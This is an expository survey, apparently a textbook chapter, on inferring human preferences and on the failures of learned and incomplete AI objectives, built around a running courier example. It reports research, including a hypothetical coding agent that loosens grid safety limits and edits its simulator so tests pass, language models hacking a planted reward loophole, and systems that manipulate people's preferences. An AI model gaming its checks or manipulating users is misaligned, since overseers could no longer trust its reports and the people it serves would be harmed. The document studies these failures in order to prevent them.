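| Time the person believes A takes | Implied cost of a crossing | Best route for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 5 minutes | B |
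| 6 minutes | 3 minutes | B |
| 9 minutes | 0 minutes | A |
| 12 minutes | −3 minutes (they enjoy it) | A |

Learning only the restrictions doesn't avoid this problem. If a designer knows that the person wants the fastest trip and sees them pass up a 4-minute route, the designer would infer that the route was prohibited, when the person was wrong about how long it takes.

The designer could test for this mistake by telling the person the true time. Someone who doesn't mind crossings should then take A on about 78% of trips, while someone who already knew the time should choose as before. But the test works only because the designer suspected this mistake and assumed that the person otherwise chooses sensibly.

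### Behaviour as a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a designer could infer without any such assumption. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is a planner, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair fits the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

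They also assume that the designer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help. Varied data can reduce the ambiguity that remains when the designer has a correct model of the person, but can't remove the ambiguity between the person's wants and their mistakes.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that follows the person's policy $\pi$ whatever the reward. This pair fits the person's behaviour, so every reward function is compatible with that behaviour.

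A planner like that describes someone whose actions have nothing to do with what they want, which is hard to take seriously. A second construction is more troubling because it keeps the connection. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If someone's behaviour fits a good maximiser of $R$, it also fits an equally good minimiser of $-R$. In the courier example, the usual account gives routes A, B and C rewards of −9, −6 and −9 minutes, and the person is more likely to take routes with higher rewards. The negated account gives them rewards of +9, +6 and +9, and the person is more likely to take routes with lower rewards. Both predict 10%, 80% and 10%. In the first account, the person wants quick trips and intact flowers and usually gets them, while in the second they want slow trips and trampled flowers and usually fail to get them. A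 courier that acted on the second account would take A or C every time and never B.

Acting cautiously doesn't protect the machine either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If each of the three routes could be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss is 2. A courier that picked routes at random could still lose 4/3 on average, if two routes were worth −1 and the third were worth 1.

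Opposite rewards can lead to the same action in ordinary life too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a full house and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is better. We would normally find out by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but that already requires assumptions about how she thinks. Examining how she reached the decision might also settle it, if we could tell what her thoughts refer to. Armstrong's later work on synthesising preferences takes this approach.

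### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that this fails in four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A program for any fitting pair is therefore almost a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
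2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into an absurd pair that fits. One such pair has a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
4. A sensible pair needs more information, because it has to specify which acts are mistakes and how big each mistake is.

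An example of the last step is an experiment in which irrelevant numbers, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change their mind when someone argues with them.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these simple operations briefly. The fourth is a plausible conjecture, but the argument about the negated pair doesn't depend on it. Two minus signs barely lengthen a program, so even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its negative would be about as simple.

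Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains when the measure includes a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the absurd pairs in step 2, but not the negated pair.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if a rival to general relativity made exactly the same predictions, we could use either theory. The choice between reward functions does matter, because two that predict the same behaviour can lead a machine to do opposite things.

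### Are modest assumptions enough?

One reader objected to Armstrong that nobody thinks people are perfect minimisers, and that simplicity is only one of many constraints a designer could use. Armstrong answered that he would need to see the constraints written out before trusting them, and that he suspected they would look trickier as they became more explicit. The reader then suggested that the planner and reward in a good pair should together predict what people do, and that the reward alone should be high for what they do, with added penalties for complexity.

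This would rule out the negated pair, whose reward is low for whatever the person usually does. However, the reward that does best on the second test gives 1 for everything the person does, so it treats every mistake as something the person wanted. The complexity penalties counteract this, but someone has to decide how strong they should be.

Armstrong was not arguing for giving up on IRL. He and Mindermann call these constraints normative assumptions, because they are assumptions about what counts as rational or as a plausible want. No amount of observation can supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

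Both sides therefore accept that the designer has to make assumptions, but they disagree about how hard these are to write down. Research on flawed demonstrators offers some evidence on this.

### Writing the mistakes into the model

The most direct approach is to list the mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. A person with $k = 1$ prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, because the \$110 counts as \$55. But the same person prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, because the two count as \$3.44 and \$3.23. Someone who discounts this way will therefore plan to wait for the \$110, then abandon the plan and take the \$100 when day 30 arrives.

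A simulated town has a vegetarian café, two doughnut shops and a noodle shop. A naive agent takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The inference method uses such trips to infer probabilities for the agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting and level of random error, all at once.

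In one test, the agent went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, while the full model gave a 59% probability that it preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, give or take 7 points. Evans and colleagues count this as a match, but the evidence is weak because that margin includes an even split.

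In another test, which resembles the courier's problem, the noodle shop was closed, and 40 people wrote down why an agent might have walked past it to the café. Both the people and the model gave more weight to explanations based on false beliefs, such as thinking the noodle shop was open, than to those based on resisting temptation. These tests compare the model with human judgement, so they show only that it makes some of the same normative assumptions as people.

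A list like this can leave things out. In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An IRL system that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting their password might seem to enjoy resetting it. A system can also be wrong about which actions were possible, and infer that people dislike things they couldn't do.

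Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, a model that allowed only for random error assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she did it, the model attributed all her behaviour to randomness and returned to roughly its original estimate. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

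A system can make these errors and still predict behaviour well. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to achieve a goal on day 100. A system that infers they like boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. One that infers the goal but gets a few details wrong may predict less accurately.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn how a person plans as well as their reward function. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out a planner that perfectly minimises reward, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the designer already knows the reward for some of the tasks.

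The planner was a neural network. Shah and colleagues tested it on random 14-by-14 grids with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. Half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. Each method was given 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward, and how often the model predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids.

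| Model of the demonstrator | Reward, average of all 12 | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

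The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. The model with no assumption about rationality predicted behaviour best, but the reward it inferred was almost worthless. Starting the network from an optimal planner fixed this, which supports the view that a modest assumption can help a lot.

Using a neural network to plan reduced the robot's performance by more than learning the biases improved it. With an exact planner instead of the network, the robot earned 98.1% when the demonstrator was optimal. The demonstrators were also simulated, each with the same bias in every task, whereas real people's biases probably vary from task to task.

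### How much a wrong model costs

If a designer knows exactly how someone is irrational, that person's behaviour may reveal more about what they want than a rational person's would. But *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, found that wrongly treating irrational people as Boltzmann-rational harmed the inference far more than any difference between the kinds of irrationality. For example, a person who looks only four steps ahead may settle for a small nearby reward without noticing a large one further off. A designer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational would infer that they value the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

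No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first proved that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward. Suppose a person can walk at any speed, and the record shows 1.37 metres per second. The designer's model of the person might be wrong only for speeds very close to 1.37, and only for certain rewards. The model is then almost entirely correct overall, but all the data fall in the narrow range where it can be wrong, so the inferred reward can be far from the true one.

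Real people are unlikely to differ from a model at exactly the points someone happened to record. Hong and colleagues' second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

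where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the true and assumed policies for the true reward. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. The courier example is similarly well behaved, since each minute of error about what the person believes changes the inferred cost of a crossing by one minute. A belief that is wrong by 5 minutes is just a large error.

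Hong and colleagues tested this on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated demonstrators who planned short-sightedly or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. They also recorded 10 people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. In every test, a better model of the demonstrator gave a more accurate inferred reward. But these were easy cases, with only one unknown number in the reward, such as the position of the landing pad. The theorem also doesn't cover how well a robot would do with a slightly wrong reward in a new environment, where the error could be magnified.

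Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out in 2023 which modelling errors are harmless. A designer who only needs the best policy can safely treat someone as Boltzmann-rational as long as that person takes the best action in each state more often than any other, however odd their other choices are. The person who doesn't mind flowers and thinks A takes 9 minutes doesn't meet this condition, because A is best for them and they usually take B. The standard models are generally not robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what each action leads to.

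### What people judge when they compare

Comparisons also need a model of the person. The usual one assumes that people prefer whichever clip contains more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount of achievable reward that a clip gives up:

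$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$. In the gate example, $V^*$ is −6 at the door and −5 at the gate. Suppose one clip shows the courier walking from the door to the gate, and another shows it walking back. Each takes a minute, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of $-6 - (-1 - 5) = 0$ and the second has a regret of $-5 - (-1 - 6) = 2$. If each minute of regret halves the odds, people should prefer the first clip by 4 to 1, which seems much more realistic.

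Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between clips of behaviour determine a reward with the right optimal policies if the comparisons are based on regret, but may not if they are based on total reward. For example, suppose a courier loses 1 point for every minute of walking. If all the clips are equally long, adding 10 points to the reward for every minute changes no comparison of totals, but the courier would then earn 9 points a minute for walking and would never arrive. In a grid world, the regret model also predicted real people's preferences better and led to better policies.

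The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, but they are less likely to do so when they know little about the task. Someone who wrongly thinks route A takes 9 minutes would misjudge clips of it too.

### People who are learning, short-sighted or constrained

Recent work deals with three ways in which demonstrators fall short. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. One of its models assumes only that the person's average shortfall per choice eventually shrinks to zero. By copying the person's last action, the observer can then eventually do about as well, on average, as the best action, but no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of the reward. If the person settles on route B, for instance, their later trips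 don't reveal whether they prefer A or C.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a stronger result for a person whose choices are always Boltzmann-rational and whose estimates of the rewards become accurate. The observer can recover all the rewards, apart from a constant, by counting how often the person takes each action. So the person's occasional mistakes are useful, provided the designer knows how the person makes them.

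Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model people who look only a limited distance ahead, and further in some situations than in others. Their method learns one reward and several policies that plan to different depths, then estimates which depths the person uses in each state. It correctly predicted 64.7% of actions for 52 people crossing a simulated road, compared with 54.9% for standard AIRL, and 71.8% for 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, compared with 62.9%. The estimated depths also correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness. However, as Shah and colleagues' table shows, better predictions don't guarantee a better inferred reward.

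Sometimes the demonstrator knows what to do but can't do it. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may have to move it along one axis at a time, even though the arm can move along several at once. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) therefore ignore the person's actions and reward the robot for getting closer to the final state. The robot also estimates its progress in states the person never reached, so it can discover shortcuts. A real arm trained this way picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for one trained by imitation learning.

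The method assumes that the person cared only about reaching the goal. A courier trained this way would attribute the detour around the flower bed to the person's limitations and cut straight across. That is right if the person was pushing a trolley that couldn't cross soil, but wrong if they were protecting the flowers.

### Are preferences the right thing to infer?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even a perfect record of someone's preferences would be the wrong target. The record would show which options the person ranks above others, but not why. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty, and may construct them differently in another situation. Two people may both avoid the flower bed, one for the gardener's sake and the other to keep their shoes clean. Only the second would also avoid a muddy field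 with no flowers.

The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. For example, a good courier might keep off flower beds no matter who ordered the parcel. In practice, these standards could look a lot like a written list of restrictions.

The machine may also change the preferences it is trying to learn. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if the only test is whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences, we can't tell a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from the sales that they like the products. In their simple model, a machine that maximises the inferred reward of an imperfectly rational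 person always gains by taking over that person's choices, even if only to make the person choose better.

These are good reasons not to treat inferred preferences as final, but role-based standards still require inference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself says that judging whether an act is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. A courier told to be helpful would still have to work out whether this person cares about the flowers or has the wrong time for route A.

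The same paper also suggests what may be the best answer to the impossibility result. This is resource rationality, the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and thought to get what they want. Habits save the effort of planning, for example, so a person might keep taking route B because timing the others is too much trouble. The assumption rules out the perfect minimiser but still allows for mistakes, and it gives more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer. It is normative, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof requires, but much weaker than perfect rationality. The designer still has to estimate how much effort thinking takes, and can keep several explanations until they imply different actions. In the courier's case, the system could then ask the person how long they think route A takes.

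## What strong optimisation does to learned and simple objectives

Suppose the person replies that route A takes 4 minutes. That rules out the false belief, so the courier can be fairly confident that crossing the flower bed is as bad as 5 extra minutes. Then the owner takes down a fence, which opens a fourth route, D. It takes 3 minutes and crosses a newly seeded lawn, where footprints would be as bad as 20 extra minutes. Here is how each route scores, in minutes.

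| Route | Learned reward | "Fewest minutes", no flower beds | What the owner wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, flower bed | −9 | forbidden | −9 |
| B, path | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| C, road | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| D, new lawn | −3 | −3 | −23 |

A courier that maximises either objective takes route D on every trip. The learned reward has no weight for new grass because nobody could walk on it while the designer was recording trips, and the rule omits it because the designer was thinking about flowers. The owner therefore loses the equivalent of 23 minutes on each delivery. The average loss from the person's own habits is 6.6 minutes, so the owner would be much better off with a courier that copied those habits.

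### Optimising part of what matters

Russell (2014) described the general form of this problem in *Of myths and moonshine*. If an objective depends on only $k$ of the $n$ variables that a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result can be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

Modest goals don't avoid this. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses the example of the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which has to fill a cauldron. If nothing else counts, a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will keep fetching water, because there might be a leak and more water makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full.

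*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises the idea as a theorem. In the model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so a system eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another. The designer's objective includes only some of the attributes.

They first show that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out will be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could score higher by lowering one of them slightly and using the freed resources for something the objective includes.

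For example, a company that recommends videos might care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Suppose the total value is the sum of the four and, because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the company maximises only revenue and engagement, it gets about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

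A total of 14.1 might still be better than where the company started. The main theorem says when optimisation is sure to end badly. Let $U(s)$ be the value of a state $s$ to people, and let $C(s) \le 0$ mean that there are enough resources for it. The condition is that

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\} \text{ is compact for every } u$$

A compact set is closed and bounded, so this condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is exactly the condition under which optimising every incomplete objective eventually takes people's utility below any given level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. If each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the last, compared with the resources it takes,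 a trade that starts out worthwhile eventually becomes a bad one.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. In one of his examples, a state has two features, $x$ and $y$, whose sum is its true value. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. If the objective counts only $x$, the system ends up with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. That total is much worse than 6 for someone who started with 3 of each, but slightly better than 4 for someone who started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. It also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although an incomplete objective can clearly do harm then too.

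Neth proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some feature the objective leaves out is currently above its minimum and any state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Under this condition, fully optimising the objective leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This seems to describe the lawn better, because saving a few minutes would not make up for destroying it. The result is still about the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins.

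### Including everything is not enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an objective that includes everything people care about can still fail if it gets the trade-offs wrong. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives meals slightly too much weight, it may spend the whole budget on cheap ingredients and let satisfaction fall to nothing.

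The courier stays on the path if the weight for new grass is high enough, even if it is inaccurate. The correct weight is 20 minutes. With a weight of 2, route D scores −5 and still beats the path. With a weight of 4, a fifth of the correct value, route D scores −7 and the courier stays on the path.

Cross and colleagues also consider an agent whose values match people's in nearly every state. In their example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which gives four possible states. The agent agrees with people about three of them but gives the fourth, a crash, the highest score, so an ideal optimiser would choose the crash. They prove that if people consider no state perfect, allowing the agent to be wrong about even one state makes this kind of catastrophe possible. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of switches, so testing them all becomes infeasible.

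This result shows what could happen, and Cross and colleagues accept that training may be unlikely to produce such strange values. A more natural mistake is to reward a step on the way to a goal as if it were valuable in itself. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000 points but is possible only about once every 100 steps, an average of 10 points a step. If the objective also gives 50 points for each step spent at a halfway point, the highest-scoring policy is to stay there forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small reward of this kind can cause severe misalignment. Reward inference seems prone to this mistake, as with the system that mistook 99 days of boring work for something the person liked.

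### A definition of catastrophe

These examples leave open how much a designer would have to specify for an objective to be safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to quantify this for rewards that depend only on outcomes, which it calls consequentialist. The designer's true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and finds the policy that maximises a proxy reward $\hat r$ rather than $r^*$.

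They define catastrophe by comparing two ways of knowing nothing:

- An uninformed policy acts without any information about the environment or what people want. A humanoid robot with a randomly initialised neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- An uninformed reward has nothing to do with what people want, but the agent that maximises it is highly capable. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce strange pictures.

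Marklund and colleagues choose a safety threshold between two baselines and call any performance below it catastrophic. The higher baseline is the performance of the best uninformed policy, which they think of as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. The lower is the performance that results from maximising an uninformed reward. Under this definition, an agent must be competent to cause a catastrophe, because an incompetent one, such as a robot that falls over, can't rearrange the world.

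A more realistic example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for having few outages and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many others to list in advance.

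### How many bits a safe reward needs

Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward. If performance is to stay at or above the threshold $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{b} + (1 - V^\dagger)\log_2 \frac{1 - V^\dagger}{1 - b}\right]$$

Here $I$ is the information in bits. The lower baseline is $b$, the average true value of what an agent achieves with the best uninformed reward, plus half a standard deviation. The attainability $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The formula uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.

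If the designer has to list safe outcomes, and each is possible in only one environment in a million, the first item will almost certainly be impossible. The list needs about a million items before the agent can expect to find one it can achieve. The expression in brackets is roughly how much information each item needs, and dividing by $p$ multiplies it by the length of the list.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. Then the expression in brackets is

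$$0.5 \log_2 50 + 0.5 \log_2 0.505 \approx 2.82 - 0.49 = 2.33$$

so the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits about what people want. A comparison between two options provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million of them. That is a lot of work, but 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs.

The result depends heavily on the attainability.

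| Highest attainability of any outcome | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits |

Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive for a coding agent. An outcome is a complete record of the agent's future observations, so they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of them. But the expression in brackets measures how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description. Even if the baseline were $10^{-100}$ instead of 0.01, the expression would rise only from 2.3 bits to 165. It would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

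The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Under this assumption, someone who objected to footprints among the roses would be no more likely than anyone else to object to footprints among the tulips. Real preferences are correlated, and a reward function is useful because a few weights can cover many situations.

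A second version of the theorem allows for some generalisation by sorting outcomes into groups. All the outcomes in a group have the same reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. The requirement now depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may be no easier than reaching a single outcome, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are possible in the same environments. Suppose instead that one group contains every way for the courier to leave the parcel at the door and stand still. The exact observations depend on the weather and who walks past, so any one of them may be a one-in-a-million event. But the courier can nearly always achieve one of them, so the attainability of the group is close to 1 and the requirement falls to about 2.3 bits.

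The theorem therefore shows that an outcome-based reward may need a great deal of information. The claim that it needs an impossible amount depends on assumptions that are hard to defend for ordinary tasks, though they may be more plausible for a superintelligent system that could choose among vast numbers of futures unlike anything people have considered.

The bound applies both to rewards written by hand and to rewards that a neural network learned from people, so it favours neither approach. It does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as training a system to imitate people. However, "outcome" is meant broadly. A penalty for crossings that a camera records would still count as outcome-based, because the recording is one of the agent's observations.

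Under the theorem, restricting actions could help. If a ban removed enough dangerous options to raise the baseline from 0.01 to 0.4, the formula's requirement would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 29,000. The designer would need to know which options to ban.

### Some pressure, but not too much

The same paper has a more encouraging result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the agent by charging it for moving away from a default policy $P_0$, which is a random choice among the best uninformed policies:

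$$\max_P \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. At zero, the agent keeps the default policy, and as $\lambda$ grows, it gets closer to maximising the proxy without limit. They prove that however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some level of pressure do better than the default, provided that some of the default policies are sometimes better than others. Under the earlier assumptions, full pressure with the same small amount of information would lead to catastrophe.

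The courier example shows why moderate optimisation pressure can be best. Suppose the courier copies the person by default, except that on one trip in 1,000 it crosses the new lawn instead of taking the road. Pressure then multiplies the odds of a route by some factor for each minute by which the learned reward favours it.

| Factor per minute | Trips over the lawn | Average cost by the learned reward | Average true cost |
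|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pressure) | 0.1% | 6.6 min | 6.6 min |
| 2 | 1.0% | 6.1 min | 6.3 min |
| 4 | 7.4% | 5.8 min | 7.3 min |
| 8 | 39% | 4.8 min | 12.6 min |
| Unlimited | 100% | 3.0 min | 23.0 min |

A little pressure mostly replaces trips across the flower bed and by road with trips along the path, which is a real improvement. More pressure moves trips from the path to the lawn. The courier's score under the learned reward keeps rising all the way down the table, so the designer can't tell from that score when to stop. The theorem doesn't give a way to find the right level either.

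### Over-optimising a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained and tested smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. Then they optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

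They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-$n$, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. If the courier drew ten routes from its default policy and took the one with the highest learned reward, it would cross the lawn on 1% of trips, rising to 63% with 1,000 draws.

In both cases the gold reward rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the results:

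$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, for example, best-of-$n$ would do best at $d = 2$, which means choosing from about 148 answers. By $d = 4$, the gain would be gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

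Random errors in the reward model would not be enough to explain the fall. If the errors are independent of the true reward and both follow a bell curve, the true gain is a fixed fraction of the apparent gain:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the true reward}}{\text{variance of the true reward} + \text{variance of the errors}}$$

With equal variances, half of any apparent improvement is real, so more optimisation would never make things worse. Because it did make things worse, the errors must have been of a more harmful kind, like the missing weight for new grass.

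Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but over-optimised by about the same amount. This is mildly reassuring, because we might expect a more capable system to exploit the reward model more. However, *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites 2022 work by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which more capable systems exploited a faulty reward more, and the increase was sometimes sudden.

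The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, such as DPO. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline. Both studies used a language model in place of human judgement, so the exact curves may differ for real people.

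Testing the reward model on fresh data can miss the problem. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic data on which the reward model passes the test and the resulting policy is still very bad. For example, suppose one trip in 1,000 in the courier's test data crosses the new lawn, and the learned reward is wrong by 20 minutes on that trip and right on all the others. Its average error is 0.02 minutes, or just over a second, yet a courier that maximises it loses 17 minutes on every trip. To be sure that the courier would stay on the path, the average error would have to be below 0.017 minutes. If lawn crossings were ten times rarer in the data, that limit would be ten times lower.

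### Hacking a program's check

The program that checks answers for a verifiable reward, called the verifier, can also be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a hack as an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) deliberately included such a loophole. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a shortcut to the reward. The reward reached nearly 0.9 in about 50 training steps. They also tested the model without the loophole to measure how well it could solve the problems.

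| Training method | Best true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Penalising large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Favouring solutions that tolerate small changes | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

The true reward improved at first, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but then fell to zero. The last method, Deng and colleagues' own, first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its parameters change. It then lets reinforcement learning change the parameters only in those directions. In the version shown here, this kept the true reward above 0.5, but the method needs clean examples to imitate as well as a verifiable reward, which makes it somewhat less simple.

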